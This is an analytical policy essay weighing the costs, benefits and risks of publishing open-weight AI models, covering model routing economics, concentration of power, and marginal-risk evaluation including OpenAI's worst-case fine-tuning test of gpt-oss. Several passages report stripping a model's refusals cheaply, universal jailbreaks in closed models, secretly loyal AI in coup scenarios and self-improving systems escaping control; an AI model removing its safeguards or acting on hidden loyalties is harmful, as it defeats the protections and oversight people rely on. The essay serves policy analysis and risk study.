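A cheap model that fails more often can still save money. Ergo cost Amazon an average of $1.41 per software engineering task, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put its cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which would make Opus about $14.10. Giving 100 tasks to Opus would then cost $1,410. Giving them to Ergo first would cost $141, and passing the 35 or so failures to Opus would add another $490, for a total of about $630. The company would save more than half and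 solve at least as many tasks, provided it could tell cheaply which of Ergo's answers were wrong. It often can for software with good automatic tests, but checking a legal opinion might cost more than the model.

Share prices are weak evidence that the most advanced models still provide more of the economic value. Borri and colleagues sorted companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use. When they measured the use of closed models, the most closely linked companies outperformed the least closely linked by 0.52 percentage points a week. With open-weight models, the gap was 0.23 points. These figures cover only investors' returns over about two years, and much of what people gain from AI is never reflected in share prices.

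### How much of the benefit needs a frontier release

Companies are already dividing their work this way. DoorDash sent harder tasks in its code review system to an American frontier model and lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, according to Eastern Mirror's account of a letter to the company from congressional committees. DoorDash said this worked better and cost less than its previous arrangement. K2.6 was older than K3, whose weights had come out four days before the letter.

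NVIDIA and the other signatories of July's open letter also recommend that organisations match each job to a suitable model, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models everywhere else. They expect this to keep AI affordable as people use it for billions of everyday tasks.

The advice to use efficient, specialised models for everyday tasks is sensible, but it weakens one argument for publishing the most capable models. If specialised models can handle these billions of tasks, most of the savings in factories, clinics and small businesses come from models well below the frontier. A developer could publish those and keep its strongest model closed without giving up much of this benefit. The signatories have other reasons for wanting strong open models, including competition and cyber defence, which need separate arguments.

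Supporters could answer that good small models depend on large ones. RedMonk notes that Google trained its open Gemma models on Gemini's outputs, and Meta trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's. But both large models were closed when their owners used them this way. An open frontier model would let anyone do the same for uses the owner hadn't thought of or didn't care about, such as a language with few speakers. That benefit does require the open model to be highly capable, and nobody seems to have measured how large the benefit is.

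A better reply for supporters is that problems needing a frontier model this year will be everyday work in a year or two, and that waiting has a cost. If an open model would save its users $2 billion a year, delaying it by six months costs them about $1 billion, less whatever they could have saved with the best open model already out. But the delay also gives people time to find out whether the model is dangerous. The threshold idea suggests that delay costs users much more when the model is the first open one good enough for many jobs than when it does slightly better on jobs open models already do.

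### Research on small and large models

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) calls open models a lifeline for academic research. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges benefiting from open models. But open models don't have to be at the frontier to support research in general. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 350 times as many as the median model in Dong and colleagues' audit.

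Small models have advantages for some safety research. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model to explain its behaviour, can run a small one on a single machine and record everything it does. Researchers studying how a certain kind of training data changes behaviour can train dozens of small models on slightly different data and compare them, which would be far too expensive with a model of K3's size. If they find an effect in small models, they learn something about how it works, but they still have to check whether it also occurs in larger ones.

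Other questions are about abilities that small models don't have. Researchers can't learn how a stronger model would carry out a deceptive plan over several hours by studying one that loses track of a plan after ten steps. Even then, they may not need the weights, because they can study a closed model's behavior through its ordinary interface, as the British and American institutes did when they compared K3's hacking with that of closed models. They do need the weights to look inside a capable model during a long task or to see what further training does to it.

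The House chairmen's report cites an assessment that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, can build complete software exploits by itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), retraining cut the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. Safeguards could also be removed cheaply from a weaker model, but an attacker would be able to do less with it.

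That result is useful, but it is an odd argument for releasing the model, because people urgently needed to know how easily strangers could remove its safeguards because strangers already had it. If Zhipu had kept the model closed, the company or a few approved researchers could have run the same test, though outsiders would have had to trust them. A frontier release therefore most benefits research by people whom developers wouldn't approve, who want to study how highly capable models work internally or to modify them. This is probably a small part of safety research, but it could matter more than its size suggests if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models.

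### The cost of running the largest models

A university group that wanted to do such work would also have to run the model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model of that size would have about eight trillion weights. He estimated that running it would take on the order of 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day, and that it might still run slowly. Lambert says nobody should treat these figures as ground truth, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size.

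If the estimate is roughly right, a private copy would cost about $3.65 million a year, excluding staff. A bank could afford that, but most clinics and university departments couldn't, so they would have to use a hosting company. For the largest models, the privacy benefit therefore goes mainly to rich organisations, which could also arrange private hosting of a closed model.

Customers who use a hosted model share the cost of the hardware. If a host's $10,000 worth of chips could handle 20,000 tasks a day, the hardware would cost 50 cents per task of daily capacity, although a slow model might not manage that many. Customers can therefore save money on models they could never run themselves. According to RedMonk, K3 costs about half as much to use as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5. Ergo is even cheaper. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists it on Amazon's cloud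 at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

The cost of a given level of capability tends to fall, so high running costs delay the benefits of a very large release more than they remove them. Until those costs fall, the largest open models help people who want a lower price much more than people who want their own copy.

### Who pays for training

The objection about investment starts with price competition. Anyone with enough chips can usually host an open model, so hosts undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Low prices benefit customers but leave little to repay the developer for training the model. Artzi points out that this is less of a problem for open-source software, because programmers can contribute their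 labour, whereas training a model also means paying for hardware and energy.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," and Amazon published Ergo a year later.

RedMonk, which counts Amazon among its clients, explains open-weight releases as a way to make money elsewhere. NVIDIA wants to sell chips, IBM wants to sell consulting, and Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue. China supports its developers through, for example, an $8 billion national AI fund. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs. Developers who still release their weights must be counting on longer-term gains or outside funding.

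Open models could also discourage investment in closed ones. Sellers of closed models would have lost the $24.8 billion that customers might have saved in 2025, about 70% of what the market spent. Companies expecting to lose that much revenue would have less reason to pay for training new models. Closed models would then improve more slowly, and so would any open models that improve by copying them, as American officials allege some do.

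This had not happened on a large scale by late 2025, when closed models still took more than 95% of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. Competition can also push a company to spend more, since the company can charge high prices only for abilities that free models lack. But open models were much less widely used in late 2025 than in 2026, so the evidence doesn't rule out a bigger effect now.

There are clearer signs that developers are becoming less willing to publish their largest models on generous terms. Moonshot's licence for K3 is more restrictive than its licence for K2. Meta, once the leading American publisher of large open models, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026, though it later released open weights. Alibaba published a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under a standard open-source licence, but put commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4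 trillion. The House chairmen add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A small business can use Alibaba's smaller model freely, and that may be enough for most of its everyday work.

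## Concentration of power

The argument from concentration of power is about what the owners of AI could do to everyone else, and its supporters expect it to grow stronger as models improve. A company gains little power over anybody from sole control of a mediocre chatbot, but if it alone controlled models as capable as the world's best engineers and strategists, it could have more power than many governments.

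Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, led the 2023 paper warning against publishing some future models, but she still thinks that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her remark from an MIT Technology Review article. Her view carries some weight because she is not enthusiastic about releasing everything.

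The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's own, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let people use theirs temporarily and under company rules. If the economy comes to depend on AI, he writes, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen", the small farmers who owned their land, or as "corporate serfs". Alexander is neutral about open weights overall and doubts that they will last.

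### The superintelligent lawyer

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a much longer version in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, which Zuckerberg expects people to be using within a few years. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want different and conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
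2. When power is spread out, people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check.
3. If only a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off.
4. Giving superintelligence to everyone spreads power widely enough to keep the checks working.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and to business, where a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others.

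Sole control of an AI model becomes far more valuable as the model becomes more capable. A slightly better lawyer wins a few more close cases, but a superintelligent one might win nearly all of them. Zuckerberg told an interviewer for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about. Meta would benefit if readers agreed, since the essay says that power will favour individuals if Meta's principles lead and large institutions if those of most other laboratories do.

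People's values conflict, and exclusive control of a very capable system would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The claim that competing interests "naturally" check each other is weaker. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues that somebody has to design checks and balances, and that competition without them can produce collusion or an arms race. Similarly, two excellent lawyers produce a fair trial only because there is also a judge, a body of law and someone to enforce the verdict.

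The example also compares one person having the lawyer with everyone having it, and skips the cases in between, which look more like the world that open weights would produce. Everyone might have the same lawyer, but a large company could run a thousand copies for a month, reading every document and rehearsing every line of questioning, while a tenant could run one copy for an afternoon. Or the company might have the new version while the tenant has last year's.

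### Owning weights without owning computers

Anyone with a model's weights still needs computing power to run it, and a few companies own most of the world's supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Nathan Lambert's rough guess is that a model the size of Claude Mythos would need about 100 H100 chips to run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, which could have run some 17,000 copies of such a model at once if used for nothing else. A university department with 100 chips could have run one. OpenAI needs about half its computing power for research, and both Lambert's and Epoch AI's figures are uncertain, but the department would be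 far behind even if the estimate of 17,000 copies were wrong by a factor of ten.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei believes AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computers too. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, but Zuckerberg also relies on the importance of computing power. Meta argues that criminals with powerful AI would not overwhelm the police because defenders will have more computing power and so will get more intelligence "from the same models". If that is right, giving two parties the same model doesn't make them equally powerful, and a government with enough computing power to outmatch criminals can also outmatch its critics.

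Open weights still reduce a host's power over its customers, because customers who dislike its prices or rules can move to another host without changing models. They also have a good deal of computing power to move to. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading laboratories were not using much of the world's AI computing power, though it expects they may take a much larger share within a few years.

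NVIDIA would also gain from this shift. Artzi notes that the company benefits financially when many developers train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. Spreading models more widely could therefore move power from the companies that make them to NVIDIA.

### Whether a model that is behind can restrain one that is ahead

Open models have lagged behind closed ones by a fairly steady margin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the lag has been about four months since January 2026, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, strongly supports open models.

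Open models that lag closed ones by four months are still close enough to hold down prices. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson reports being willing to pay ten times the current price for AI, and warns that a few companies could take that extra money if customers had no open models to fall back on. An open model only has to be good enough that customers would rather switch to it than pay ten times as much.

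Prices are only one kind of power, though. In a lawsuit, a cyberattack or a war, the result depends on how strong each side is compared with the other, so it matters how much better the leading model is, as well as how many months ahead. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind, then closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

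R = 2^(L/D)

By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. If open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (R ≈ 1.74), so when an open model can manage a seven-hour task, a closed one can manage a task of about twelve hours. In the table, the lag stays the same while progress speeds up.

| Doubling time | Lag | How many times longer the closed model's tasks are |
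|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 4.4 months | 1.7 |
| 2.75 months | 4.4 months | 3 |
| 1.1 months | 4.4 months | 16 |

Task length is a poor measure of power, and only the first row uses real data, but the table shows why a steady lag can still be a concern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that if growth keeps accelerating, a country or company with a small initial lead will pull proportionally further ahead even when everyone is on the same path, and may be able to make its temporary advantage permanent.

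The gap between open and closed models could also narrow. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Alexander says that a gap of roughly six months has lasted for several years, and Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

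The most worrying case is in Zuckerberg's essay. Meta says that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and that an AI system able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each unit of electricity. If the gain were 100 times, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would produce slightly more intelligence than everyone else combined could produce with the other 99%. Publishing last quarter's weights would not help restore the balance, because the advantage would come from a discovery that the published model didn't contain.

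Zuckerberg answers that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that Meta and others should build enough data centres for most of the world's AI to keep serving people's own goals. This may be reasonable, but it depends on a close race and on very large companies, including Meta, building many data centres. Platformer makes the more basic complaint that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who has the systems when it is no longer clear that anyone can control them.

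Alexander treats open models' lag behind closed ones as a safety feature, because if open models turn out to be dangerous, people will have had six months to learn of the danger from closed models and prepare. That is sensible, but a lead big enough to keep dangerous open models in check is also big enough that open models couldn't limit the power of whoever has it. Supporters who rely on this lead for safety therefore can't also assume the gap is small when they discuss power.

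### Using the model and building the next one

In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why open models now seem less frightening to him than they did in 2016. He and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become "their own frontier lab". Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, because improvement takes so much computing power.

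This makes open weights safer but a weaker remedy for concentrated power. The yeoman in Alexander's comparison owned land that would grow another crop next year, whereas the owner of a downloaded model depends on some company to publish a better one.

Alexander's footnote overstates the point a little, because people do improve open models for their own purposes. The Ukrainian government chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model, and explains in a Tony Blair Institute report that it sees sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer", the part that fits a model to local needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that open weights let organisations study and build on leading models, even if they could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one. But a ministry that teaches Gemma Ukrainian law still can't turn it into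 a rival to Google's next Gemini.

The cost of building that rival keeps rising. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most developers of open models have far less to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open models, combined.

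*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a developer that publishes weights but keeps the data secret and has sole access to the computers has given away a model but not the ability to produce or contest one. Any restraint that open models place on the leading companies therefore depends on a small number of other companies continuing to publish. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that most of them probably lack a lasting reason to do so. Publishing used to bring them free improvements from outside programmers, but models have become so interchangeable that closed ones can run in the same software. The paper considers chip sellers such as NVIDIA more likely to keep publishing.

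Having a copy of a model's weights does not always give a company the right to use them without conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some of the conditions in developers' licences. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, though it published the fourth under a standard open-source licence. Zhipu requires very large businesses to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3. Few courts have considered such terms, but a company that wants to stay within the law still depends partly on the developer's permission.

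### Wide access without open weights

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the investor Gavin Baker thinks that if AI is dangerous, the only two responses are to let a few companies and politicians control it or to spread it as widely as possible. Zuckerberg's plan fits neither, because it mainly promises billions of people a free service that runs on computers Meta owns. People who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction. The plan discusses open models briefly, among its policy proposals, where Meta says it will resume releasing "some" of them.

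The best-known recent version of the argument, Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, mostly supports wide access, which closed models can also provide. A superintelligent lawyer would be just as good in court if it ran on a company's servers, and customers could switch between companies that offered one. The essay's auction of computing power wouldn't make customers equal, though. Daly, in a response with the same title, remarks that an auction gives computing power to whoever pays most, and that the essay uses the word "access" both for planning weekend recipes and for fighting a major lawsuit. Open weights have the same problem, since their users have to pay for chips.

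Power can be spread without publishing model weights. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, perhaps with systems secretly loyal to one person or with sole access to superhuman planning and hacking. It recommends that developers check systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If the danger is that one general or chief executive will have a capability nobody else has, giving it to a legislature, the courts and rival companies would remove much of that danger without also giving the capability to criminals who have enough chips to run the model.

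Even when access to a model is shared, someone still decides who gets it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos a useful precedent, but notes that it let a few private actors choose who could prepare for a threat on the scale of a state attack.

Providers also have their own interests. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) describes a policy that let Anthropic give worse answers, without telling them, to customers who seemed to be using its model to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

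Open weights have an advantage over competing services when people need an AI that a powerful company or government doesn't control. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord can safely use an AI lawyer that runs on Meta's servers, but someone suing Meta might prefer one that doesn't. Competition helps if another company will provide one, but there may be few others. Hrant Kostanyan writes in a World Economic Forum article that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through developer interfaces. A government can also give orders to all three, as one did to Anthropic in June. Alexander concedes that people could stay independent without open weights, but thinks the other routes are "fewer and harder".

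### Spreading power to hostile states and groups

A developer that publishes weights can't choose who gains power from them. CSET lists less concentration in the AI industry among the benefits of open models, and their use by America's adversaries and malicious groups among the risks. The courtroom example leaves out this difficulty because both sides in a lawsuit have agreed, or can be forced, to accept the verdict, while a terrorist group has made no such agreement.

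States can do more with a published model than most people can, because they have more computers and trained staff. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* asks what states would do with open models only a year behind the frontier if they feared a permanent shift in global power. A state that thinks it is about to lose power permanently might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

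In his reply to the July letter, Amodei takes a different view of authoritarian governments. He mainly fears that one will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Anthropic considers it "irrelevant" whether such a government's models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. Anthropic therefore wants to restrict China's supply of chips, which would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

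That argument is convincing for a secret military model. Publishing a different, weaker model would not protect anyone from it, and banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not stop China from building it. But Amodei is discussing models that an authoritarian state makes, and openness matters more when the leading model is American. In the same reply, he complains that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If an American company published its strongest weights, those developers could download the model instead of distilling it. They would still need chips to run it on a large scale, but they would not have to train it.

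### A greater danger and a weaker remedy

The danger of concentrated power can grow while open weights become less useful against it. The benefit of an open release is H × s, where H is the harm that concentration would do without the release and s is the share of that harm the release would prevent. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the best models can do | Harm from concentration (H) | Share prevented by open weights (s) | Benefit |
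|---|---|---|---|
| Help with office work | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Replace most experts | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Improve themselves rapidly | 200 | 2% | 4 |

In the first row, the main danger is high prices, and a slightly worse free model deals with that well. In the second row, the owners of the largest data centres can run far more experts than anyone else, but ordinary people still have some. In the last row, the danger is twenty times as great as in the first, and releasing the model does less good because an open model that is a few months old may hardly matter.

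The share would stay higher if running a strong model became cheap enough for a town council, if progress slowed, or if the leading companies published their newest models immediately. Immediate publication would also remove the time to prepare that Alexander counts on.

Some supporters of open-weight models have already concluded that releasing weights is not enough. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could use frontier-scale computing without joining a private laboratory. This would address the shortage of computing, which downloading a model does not. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards ideas those companies have overlooked.

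## How much risk an open release adds

Criminals and hostile states can download a published model as easily as anyone else. Many supporters of open weights accept this but reply that it changes little, because attackers can already search the web, trick a closed model into helping, or use another open model. These supporters judge a release by its marginal harm, M(c) in the notation used earlier, and expect it to be close to zero for most models.

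Marginal harm is the right thing to ask about. If a recipe for a poison is on the first page of search results, a model that repeats it makes nobody more dangerous. But anyone who claims that a model adds little risk needs to say what they are comparing it with, because a different comparison can completely change the answer.

### A method in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats, and applies it to two kinds of misuse. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

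| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, automate the search for flaws | Individuals, often in online groups, alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers have had automated tools for years | Photoshop and face-swapping software already existed, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images of women |
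| 3. Assess existing defences | Companies use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real cases, because an adapted model lets a non-expert depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems | Defence is hard, though authorities can act against specially adapted models and the sites that spread the images |
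| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and stronger models don't upset the balance | People will go on misusing models already in circulation |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk involving software flaws but considerable risk involving sexual images. So even in early 2024, the method did not support a general claim that open models add no risk.

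The paper also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. Those six studies had not, by themselves, shown whether open models increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. Supporters of open models are therefore mistaken when they cite the paper as proof of safety.

The paper's assessment of hacking is out of date. It dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and Kapoor and colleagues had found no evidence that attackers had used an open model to find software flaws automatically. In 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's latest open model could build complete exploits on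 its own. The low rating also depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly, which is one of the method's strengths because later readers can see exactly what to recheck.

The method still works for a new model if somebody repeats the steps with current evidence. Its inventors acknowledged that it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control.

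### Whether earlier false alarms are reassuring

Some supporters of open release argue from past cases rather than from an analysis of the risks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It published the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The laboratories carried on, and by early 2025 anyone could download models that beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. No catastrophe followed in either case, so these supporters doubt warnings about the next release.

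The record of past releases carries some weight, because anyone who predicted a disaster from GPT-2 was wrong, and a forecaster who is wrong repeatedly deserves less trust. But many of the people worried about future models never predicted that past ones would cause a disaster. Seger and colleagues, for instance, worried in 2023 mainly about models still to come. Both they and people who think every model is safe to publish expected a quiet few years, so the record can't do much to show which side is right.

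Safe releases can raise both the chance that no model will ever be dangerous to publish and the chance that the next, more capable one will be. Suppose there are ten levels of capability. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them is dangerous to publish, and a 50% chance that danger begins at one of the ten, with each equally likely. Each level then has a 5% chance of being where danger begins. If developers publish models at the first four levels and nothing goes wrong, the chance that no level is dangerous rises from 50% to 62.5%. The chance that danger begins at the fifth level also rises, from 5% to 6.25%, because the first four have been ruled out.

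The calculation assumes that the four safe releases provide no evidence about where danger might begin. If they showed that experts consistently overestimate what models can do for an attacker, the 6.25% should be lower. They may have shown that for disinformation, where the fear was about the volume of text. They are much weaker evidence about hacking, because nobody in 2019 could run a test in which a language model attacked a company network from start to finish. Today's warnings rest partly on tests of that kind, so people can check them without having to trust whoever gives the warning.

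Open models have also harmed individuals. By 2024 people were using open image models to make sexual pictures of specific women and girls, and a history that includes only catastrophes would omit these victims.

### Three baselines

Supporters who say that an open release adds little risk usually compare the new model with web search, closed models with their safeguards on, or the open models already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal with a certain plan has a 2% chance of success using web search, 10% using publicly available closed models, 28% using the best existing open model, and 30% using the new one. The new model adds 28 percentage points to the chance of success compared with web search, 20 compared with closed models, and 2 compared with the best existing open model.

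Early work on biological risk usually compared models with web search. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly help people find the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. This comparison was reasonable when models mostly repeated what was already on the web. But web search can't examine a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, or repeatedly try different ways to break into a network, so the gap between models and search engines should grow as models become more capable.

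How much risk an open model adds compared with closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker will choose the closed model with the weakest safeguards, and if that one is easy to jailbreak, an open model of similar ability adds little risk. If closed companies improve their safeguards, the same open model adds more risk. This comparison correctly describes the attacker's options, though it can seem unfair to the open developer, whose model hasn't changed.

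An open release appears to add the least risk when the new model is compared with existing open models. A model no better than one already on Hugging Face adds almost no risk, even if both are dangerous. By this comparison, each release adds little risk however capable models become, provided each is only slightly better than the last.

For a developer deciding whether to release one model today, it makes sense to measure the added risk against everything attackers can actually get, including other open models. This baseline makes less sense for a government or an industry body writing a rule for all releases, because the rule will determine which open models exist when the next developer makes the same comparison. The rule-maker would learn more from a comparison with the world before any of those releases.

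### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply to the July letter that people should test whether open models increase the risk rather than deciding in advance. OpenAI had attempted such a test a year earlier, before releasing gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

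Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused dangerous requests. That reveals little about a model that anyone can alter, so OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make theirs. They made versions of the larger model that no longer refused such requests, and trained them to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

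OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test. The first, about absolute risk, was whether such an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both.

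In biology, the researchers compared their altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, when both could browse the web. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. When the researchers tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web access, some existing open model scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

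In hacking, extra training made no clear difference. Without hints, the model failed in its attacks on all five simulated networks, and o3 did no better. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer might manage that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would probably get caught.

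This was a serious attempt to measure the right thing, although OpenAI was assessing its own product. The researchers gave special training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the other open models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

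The biology tests used a version of o3 that never refused a request, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. The comparison therefore doesn't account for o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the scores suggest. OpenAI also had a more capable model than o3. It had released ChatGPT Agent a few weeks before gpt-oss and was already treating it as High capability in biology.

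The reasons gpt-oss failed the hacking tests matter more for later models than its scores do. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and every developer was trying to fix them for commercial reasons. A company that fixed them so its next model could do a day's office work unsupervised would also remove much of what had made gpt-oss a poor hacker.

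### Small steps and a rising total

Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release was a large step. In the invented example below, developers agree to publish a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than three percentage points over the best open model already available.

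| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added over the last open model | Added over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (web search only) | 1% | | |
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 3 points | 5 points |
| Third | 9% | 3 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 12% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 3 points | 14 points |

All five releases pass, and the attacker ends up fifteen times as likely to succeed. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little. But nobody can withdraw an open model, so every release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. If the developers had agreed to stay within ten points of web search, they would have stopped at the third release.

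The total risk may also rise faster than you would expect from small improvements in a model. An attack on a company network involves a chain of actions, and one failure can end it. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 32 steps right, and the steps are independent, it completes the chain about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. In a real attack, a good hacker can recover from a mistake, but an improvement that looks minor on a test of individual skills can still make a large difference to a whole operation.

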